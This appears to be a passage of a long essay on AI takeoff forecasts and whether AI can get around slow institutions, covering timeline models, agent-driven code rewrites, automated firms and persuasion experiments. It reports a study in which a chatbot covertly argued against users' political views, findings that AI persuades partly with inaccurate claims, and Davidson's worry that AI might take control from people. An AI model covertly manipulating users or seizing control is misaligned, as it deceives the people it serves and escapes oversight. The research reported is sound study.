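METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests whether a fast takeoff needs AI to surpass people at everything. Its model has eight inputs instead of 33, and leaves out both complete automation of coding and superhuman research taste. The median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is still late 2032, and in most simulations research output grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. If the model is right, the human advantage in judgement could last for years and only delay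 the takeoff.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The Automated Coder is an AI so good at coding that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reached similar dates in August by extrapolating how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI makes programmers twice as fast. He assumed that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. That difference must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

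His uncertainty about human productivity has a limited effect on his forecast. If AI made programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the forecast date would move back by about a year. If the speed-up doubled every ten months instead of five, the date would move to early 2030. Surveys that overstate the speed-up therefore make the forecast only somewhat too early, unless they also overstate how quickly the speed-up is growing.

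METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast changed the forecasts again. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that AI would be able to replace the best human researchers before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project thought this would probably happen in 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the acceleration put progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. Much of this change in the forecasts is based on that uncertain estimate for one company.

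The 2027 forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August the AI Futures Project said that some of its forecasters had already assumed this in earlier updates, and that from then on all its forecasts would describe progress as fast as is technically feasible. These forecasts therefore don't account for a government halting training or a laboratory pausing to test a dangerous model. One forecaster, Brendan Halstead, did allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. He gave a 25% chance that such steps would make the last stretch, from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, take at least six months.

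### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra also started from METR's finding and gave the shortest estimate, writing in the subtitle of a November essay that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

Compounding could work that fast if each year's worth of progress produced models that doubled the pace of research. A laboratory working at twice the old pace makes a year's worth of progress in six months. The next year's worth then takes three months, the one after that six weeks, and so on. The total stays under 12 months however many rounds there are. If each round raised the pace by only 20%, the total would stay under three years. If ideas got harder to find quickly enough to cancel the further speedup from better models, each round would keep taking six months and there would be no explosion.

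Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the acceleration compounds, and their estimate was below the threshold. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if the loop has become much stronger since then, METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, and computing power for experiments does not become too scarce.

Even a short human step would have a large effect on a series of ever-shorter research rounds. If people took a month to test and approve each new generation of AI models, a laboratory could never complete more than 12 rounds a year. That month would hardly matter in the first round, but it would soon take up most of each round as the other work got faster. Such delays affect the fastest forecasts more than whether people still do 5% or 10% of the research, and most of the takeoff models leave these delays out.

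### From laboratories to growth

Forecasts of economic takeoff depend much more on what people do with AI. Davidson's model includes an economy that adopts AI immediately. In his simulations, world output is growing by about 9% a year five years before AI can do every cognitive task, and fast enough to double in about eight months one year before. Davidson thought these rates were too high because the model omits adoption delays, and he expected economic effects to lag behind capabilities in most fields.

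GATE, a model of automation and the economy from the research group Epoch AI, has median settings that give a date of 2034 for AI that can do almost everything, according to the AI Futures Project. Its elasticity of substitution is 0.61, about twice Jones and Tonetti's. If machines did 90% of tasks without limit and displaced workers moved to the rest, output could rise about 370-fold with Epoch AI's figure but only 27-fold with Jones and Tonetti's. Economists can therefore disagree enormously about growth even when they leave out the effects of regulators and unions, as both of these estimates do.

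In Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, US growth reaches 2.5% by 2075 in one and approaches 10% by 2040 in the other. Both also leave out refusal and new rules. The slower one reflects some of this indirectly, because it is based on past automation, when firms also had to deal with unions and regulators.

Extrapolating AI companies' revenue is a cruder method, but it measures adoption, since customers have to choose to pay. The AI Futures Project used Epoch AI's data from late 2025, when the leading companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The project gives this method little weight because every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach $100 trillion in 2038, and if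 it grew 50% a year, in about 2046. Slower adoption could therefore delay this milestone by 15 years even if the technology were ready in 2031.

Company executives expect something close to Cowen's forecast. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Ivan Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives. Nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. They know their own organisations well, but probably know less about what the next models will be able to do.

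### The estimates side by side

| Forecast | Takeoff | Result | Allowance for human limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson for Open Philanthropy | Research | About 3 years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all | Remaining human tasks, but no delays in adoption |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Research | Not yet self-sustaining (9% a point, 15% needed) | Reported gains from using AI, but no political limits |
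| Tadepalli | Research | Self-sustaining in 49% of simulations | A shrinking set of human-only tasks |
| Lifland and colleagues | Research | AI able to replace the best researchers, probably in 2027 | No deliberate slowdown |
| Cotra | Research | Superintelligence within a year if acceleration compounds | A simple extrapolation with no new delays |
| Jones and Tonetti | Economic | Growth of 2.5% by 2075, or nearly 10% by 2040 | Tasks that need people, but no new rules or refusal |
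| Cowen | Economic | Growth of about 2.5% a year | Slow institutions, rules and opposition |

Many of these forecasts are compatible. Cowen could accept that AI will outperform every researcher at Anthropic in 2027 and still expect hospitals and universities to take decades to change. Lifland and colleagues could accept 2.5% growth for several years after 2027, because their forecast doesn't depend on institutions like hospitals adopting AI.

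But the forecasts can be treated separately only for a time. Davidson expected adoption to lag at first, but thought AI well above human ability might remove the delays by speeding up adoption or taking control from people. Cowen's figure could still be right after a very fast research takeoff only if superhuman AI still had to wait for human institutions.

Some disagreements are about what AI will be able to do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions) said 2047. Because the question was about ability, slow adoption can't explain why these dates are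 20 years later than the AI Futures Project's.

Part of the difference comes from the breadth of the milestone, since AI could surpass AI researchers long before it surpassed every lawyer and teacher. The panel also answered before METR's report on Anthropic. But a research takeoff as fast as Cotra's extrapolation is hard to reconcile with AI needing another 20 years to match a good accountant. In an earlier METR study, from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Most of these forecasters doubted that research would accelerate that much, so their disagreement with the AI Futures Project was not only about human limits outside research, such as those in hospitals.

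Human limits change estimates of research takeoff and economic growth by very different amounts. In models of research takeoff, the tasks that only people can do usually matter less than computing power or the efficiency of AI, though a deliberate slowdown could matter more than either. In the economy, adoption and rules could determine whether growth is 2.5% or several times higher.

### Fast laboratories in a slow economy

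Suppose that by 2029 AI research goes ten times as fast as it did in 2025, but the US economy still grows by 2.5% a year. Progress would be fastest where computers can check the results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that long-standing mathematical problems might be solved and computational chemistry might lead to new materials, while messier fields would improve slowly. A patient might read about a promising new molecule every week and still get the same treatment as in 2025, because the molecules would still be waiting for trials. Most people would have better software, but their jobs would be much the same.

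Small leads between laboratories would become large ones. At ten times the old pace, a company six months ahead of its rival would be ahead by what used to take five years of research. A government that judged AI by growth and employment figures might not notice, because those figures would look normal.

Davidson thought that slow adoption could remove an important warning, the years when AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy but is not yet powerful enough to overpower humanity. He expected delays in adoption to make this period many years shorter than his model predicted, and thought that AI might even become that powerful before it added trillions. Slow economic change would then be a poor guide to how much time was left to make AI safe.

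Slow adoption of AI by hospitals and offices could eventually slow AI research too, by limiting how much laboratories can spend. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure. If that grew fourfold every year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year by late 2029, or 7–8% of US GDP. Customers won't pay that much for AI they haven't learned to use. Investors can cover the difference for a while, and Cunningham and colleagues note that investors already finance most of what the laboratories spend, but research would slow if they became unwilling to continue.

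## Can AI get around slow or unwilling people?

The best reply to Cowen is that AI can do the work of the people who are holding things up. By contrast, a mill owner who bought an electric motor still needed managers, mechanics and weavers, so the motor helped only as much as they let it. If the people holding things up keep their jobs, AI might persuade them to change their minds, create enough wealth to pay them for what they lose, or help a competitor take their customers. A company that wants to use AI can also move to a country with looser rules. This section considers only lawful options, not fraud or force.

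### Rewriting a program with fewer people

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, gets more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that made Bun crash. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. In May 2026, he used up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at once to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, which cost about $165,000 at customer prices.

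That is about 33 times as fast, with a third as many people. The estimate is Sumner's own, and he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The 11 days also run only until he accepted the new code, before he was confident enough to release it. His team then did 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced.

Part of the gain came from having fewer people to coordinate. Three engineers have to agree on how to translate each pattern in the code, whereas Sumner settled this with Claude in about three hours and had it write a guide for all the agents. Sumner still had to coordinate the agents. If 64 workers all had to deal with each other, there would be 2,016 links between them, by the formula behind Brooks's law. He avoided most of these by having agents translate separate files, but about two minutes into the first full run the agents began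 to disrupt each other's work. He had to forbid the commands that caused this and split the agents into four groups, each with its own copy of the code.

A fast team also loses less time to colleagues who change a program while the team is rewriting it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months usually runs late. Colleagues keep adding features to the old program, so after nine months the team has six more months of features to copy. If each round leaves two-thirds as much work as the one before, the rewrite takes 27 months in total. At 30 times the speed, the first round takes nine days, and the features colleagues add in that time take only about five hours to copy.

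GitHub, which Microsoft owns, did something similar with the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer, led the move to Rust, which produced more than 800,000 lines of code in about 14.5 weeks. He writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) that nobody could have afforded a rewrite this large before AI agents. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), he estimated that it cost about $120,000 plus three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

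GitHub advertised this as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the new software to other programs, although no human read all 800,000 lines. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) adds that GitHub merged the change in 128 pull requests while it kept releasing new versions. Toub needed far less of his colleagues' time than before, but he still relied on their cooperation.

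Both projects had owners who wanted the change and could approve it. Sumner merged the new version of Bun himself. The projects also had a clear standard of success, because the new program was supposed to do what the old one did. Bun's existing tests make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so Sumner could run them unchanged on the new version. Chacon reports in *Grit* that agents rewrote Git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and that their version passes all of the original's tests. Engineer's Codex says that agents still tend to miss an old program's hidden behaviour, and that new products are harder because people often have to try them before they know what they want.

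A hospital that replaces its records system has to satisfy doctors, billing staff and regulators, who may disagree about what the system should do. AI could write the software in days, but the hospital could still take years to switch. Anthropic sells agents for this kind of work, yet its guide *How to prepare for AI-driven code modernization projects* says that "change management still sets the pace".

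Needing fewer people may help most with projects that nobody would otherwise approve. Sumner says his team would never have spent a year on the rewrite and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. Because the rewrite took only 11 days, he didn't have to persuade anyone to stop other work for a year.

### Companies with no human staff

If an organisation won't change, a new one can take its customers. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel (2025) imagines the extreme case of companies where AI does every job, including the chief executive's. Such a company could make a million copies of its best engineer, or copy a whole team that works well together. Copies of the chief executive could replace all 30,000 of Google's middle managers. A central AI could then learn from everything the copies had seen.

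Because the company would be made of software, it could also copy itself and open a second branch exactly as well run as the first. Patel quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best-run companies don't multiply until they have replaced all the others. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied. The Indian weaving firms had this problem, since good management hardly spread from one family's business to the next.

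Patel is only 25% sure that his essay is roughly right, and parts of it look too optimistic. He expects almost no miscommunication between copies, but Sumner's agents got in each other's way within minutes. Copies of one executive would also share that executive's mistakes. Patients got GLP-1 drugs partly because people at Novo Nordisk disagreed with people at Pfizer and Lilly, and there would be fewer such disagreements if a handful of copied minds ran most companies. Patel accepts that a very large company could lose touch with its market, so he thinks it would still need to learn from profits and losses when it was wrong.

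In 80,000 Hours' 2024 podcast *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman makes a broader argument about competition once AI can do almost any human job. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which costs a fifth of a cent an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. An AI that needed a thousand times as much power would still use only $2 of electricity an hour, so an employer paying people $50 an hour for the same work would struggle to compete, unless the chips were very expensive. Shulman thinks AI could do the work of billions or trillions of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, where there are now millions, and that it would be surprising if such a large change left everything else as it was.

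Low costs give a new firm a reason to enter a market, but it still has to win customers, which can happen quickly where they are free to switch. The economists Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found in 2006 that nearly all the growth in US retail productivity during the 1990s came from more productive shops opening and less productive ones closing.

Suppose firms built around AI start with 1% of a market. To reach half, their sales must grow 99-fold relative to those of the old firms. That takes about 30 years if this ratio grows by 17% a year, 11 years at 50%, and less than seven at 100%. Cowen's guess that slow organisations would take 30 years to replace therefore implies that their challengers have a fairly small advantage.

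This may well be right in the sectors he has in mind. A tax office has no competitors. A new American university needs accreditation before its students can get federal loans, and in many states a new hospital must get a certificate that the area needs one. An AI firm could be much better than the existing providers and still wait years for permission to compete with them.

### Can AI talk people round?

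AI is already better than expert humans at changing minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, then discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human. Champion debaters, who had prepared for hours and could win up to £1,000, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

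In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI seems to have won because it could supply more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and people could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

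Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

The people in these experiments had also agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group had a version that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

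The covert version mostly failed because basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, and 40% of the group still never saw a mention. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, it moved the others by about 1.7 points.

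Open persuasion could matter a great deal when only a few people have to agree, such as a company's directors, but it is much weaker against mass opposition. Suppose 70% of voters oppose a data centre, so its developer has to win over 20% of the electorate for a tie. If one voter in ten agreed to talk to the developer's AI, and this raised support among them by 21 points, opposition would fall by only about two points. Most of that shift would probably disappear if the vote came six months later, and opponents could use AI to argue back.

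Basic income is also an easier subject than most because few Americans have firm opinions on it, which is partly why Velez and colleagues chose it. A dockworker who expects a machine to take his job has a firm opinion based on good reasons, not on a mistake that a chatbot could correct.

AI may do more by advising people who already want a change. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman imagines a government that wants a vaccine quickly and asks an AI what is causing the delay. The AI could name an official to replace or a regulation to cancel. Such advice would help leaders who didn't know the cause. It would have helped less with Covid challenge trials, because review boards already knew that such trials could be faster and had other reasons to refuse.

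### Paying people who lose

Some people will accept a technology they dislike if someone compensates them for their losses. In 1960, dockworkers on the US West Coast gave up many of the work rules that protected their jobs, and in return shipping companies paid about $29 million into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay. But unions don't always want to make such a deal, even when they could. East Coast dockworkers kept their protection from full automation in their latest contract.

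Fair compensation can be easy to calculate. If a machine saves an employer $50,000 a year, and the worker it replaces has to take a job that pays $15,000 less, the employer can make up the whole difference and still keep $35,000. But the worker has to trust the employer to keep paying, and nobody can compensate losers who can't be identified, such as a graduate whom a company would have offered a job in 2030 if it hadn't automated the work.

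Offering money can also make people less willing. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site there, and 51% said yes. When they asked again, this time offering each resident thousands of dollars a year, only 25% agreed. Some people had apparently seen acceptance as a civic duty and didn't want to be paid for it. Payments to communities near data centres might work better, because many of the complaints there are about money, particularly higher electricity bills.

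Companies can't lawfully pay a regulator for approval, but they can shorten the wait for a decision by funding more reviewers. US drug companies have done this since 1992 through fees paid to the FDA.

### Moving elsewhere

A company that can't get permission in one place may get it in another. Biotech companies often run their first human trials in Australia, where many trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, without a full review by the national regulator. This saves time early on, but the company still needs FDA approval to sell the drug in the United States.

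Moving to another jurisdiction works best for products that can be sent back to the customer, such as software. It does little for a patient who needs nursing or a city that needs a railway. The host country can also change its rules. Próspera, a zone in Honduras with its own business rules, attracted companies offering experimental gene therapies. In 2024 the country's Supreme Court ruled that the law allowing such zones was unconstitutional.

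Success abroad could put pressure on governments, especially if they fear a rival. Shulman's reasoning about competition implies that a country that held back would lose wealth and power to one that didn't. Suppose a country's economy is half the size of its rival's and grows by 20% a year while the rival's grows by 2.5%. The smaller economy would catch up in about four and a half years, and the rival's politicians would be asking which rules to drop long before then. If it grew by 4.5% instead, catching up would take 36 years, and most politicians would leave the problem to their successors.

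Competition between countries becomes a strong reason to loosen rules only after some country has overcome its own slow institutions. If hospitals and ministries are slow everywhere, no government falls far behind by tolerating the delays. Governments can also loosen rules for data centres and weapons but not for schools and hospitals.

### What AI can't get around

Ownership and law give people vetoes that don't depend on their skill. A landowner, for example, can refuse to sell however capable the buyer's AI is. Some of these vetoes may become more valuable as AI improves. Patel expects that once companies can copy labour cheaply, they will depend more on intellectual property and on data about their industry. The owners of such data can refuse to share it.

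The details of a legal rule determine how much it slows AI. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires company directors to be human, but a company with a million AI workers could meet that requirement with one willing person. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on ordinary medical wards. A hospital there that wants to treat ten times as many patients at once needs about ten times as many nurses, however good its AI is.

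Physical work takes time even when everybody agrees to it. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history, describes companies that operate without human managers in the 2030s but still need people for much of the physical work until cheap general-purpose robots arrive late in the decade. If the world had a million such robots and doubled the number every year, reaching a billion would take ten years. The factories that made them would need land, power and permits, so people living nearby could influence whether they were built.

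Opposition may grow as AI gets better at avoiding obstacles. Shulman thinks measures such as a pause would have much more political momentum once AI's abilities were obvious. Velez and colleagues expect open attempts at persuasion to provoke more backlash than covert ones. A company with no employees would also have fewer voters on its side when politicians proposed to tax or ban it.

Better AI should gradually make lack of skill less of a bottleneck, and bad management too wherever customers can move to a better firm. Neither change needs the consent of the people causing the delay. People also tend to become less reluctant as they see others benefit from a technology, or if they are paid to accept it.

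A law can last as long as enough people want to keep it. As AI improves, people give up more by keeping laws that restrict its use, so some of those laws will probably be repealed. But voters could understand what they are giving up and still want human nurses or judges. Speeding up that part of the economy would require changing what voters want, and experiments so far suggest that AI can't do this across a whole electorate for long.
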